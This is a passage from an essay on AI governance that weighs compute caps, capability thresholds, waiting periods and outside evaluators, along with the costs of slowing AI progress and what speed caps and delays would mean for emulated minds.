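Inspectors can't detect a fast mind from its electricity use alone, because one em at k = 1,000 uses about as much power as 50 at k = 20. They would need a trustworthy meter inside the computer. A cap on total computing is easier to check from outside, since large data centers are hard to hide. Lifland favors such caps for AI research, while Amodei would rather block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei's approach targets the danger more directly, but it is hard to judge what a model can do and how safe it is.

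A waiting period is even harder to verify. Inspectors would have to know what a company's staff and AI agents were using the new model for, and the exemption for safety work could be disputed, since an experiment that made training more stable might improve both safety and capability. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly supports this but notes that evaluators have received less access than companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also expects a company could easily game the written risk reports the law would require.

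Verification can backfire if it reveals too much. Sandberg cites a model of several teams racing to build the first transformative AI, in which safety work slows each team down. In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how far the others have progressed. Inspectors should therefore report whether a company has obeyed the rules, but not how good its unreleased AI systems are.

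*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that without international agreement, national rules could simply help countries that don't adopt them. It suggests that a large lead could let a country slow down, and that the country might keep its lead by promising to share the benefits. It also suggests starting the acceleration earlier, so that the same progress is spread over more years and the fastest period is less extreme. This would leave less time to prepare before the acceleration began, so it makes sense only if people would learn more during a gradual change than before it.

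### What slowing down costs

A slowdown can lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a slowdown delayed a cure by two months for a disease that kills a million people a year, about 170,000 more would die. A slowdown is justified only if the extra time prevents something worse, so it matters what companies and governments do with it. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei would use the time to improve monitoring, alignment, testing and the study of what happens inside models.

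The harms to fast minds would be different. A speed cap wouldn't hurt an em directly, because it would think the same thoughts at k = 20 as at k = 1,000, though the outside world would seem to move 50 times faster. Suppose the em can expect 300 subjective years of useful life. The cap spreads them over 15 calendar years instead of less than four months, which may do it little harm. But if the em era ended after two calendar years, as Hanson thinks it might, the em would have lived only 40 of those 300 years. The unused computing could have run 49 other ems at k = 20, so the total amount of thinking need not fall, but the em would still lose 260 years of its own life.

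Waiting periods would be worse for minds that kept running at full speed. A kilo-em that needed permission to improve its mind would wait 164 subjective years under a 60-day rule and 247 under a 90-day rule. By the time permission came, it might be too inflexible to benefit. A whole community could avoid this by pausing together. Its members would experience no delay and lose no time with each other, but people outside the community would decide when to wake them.
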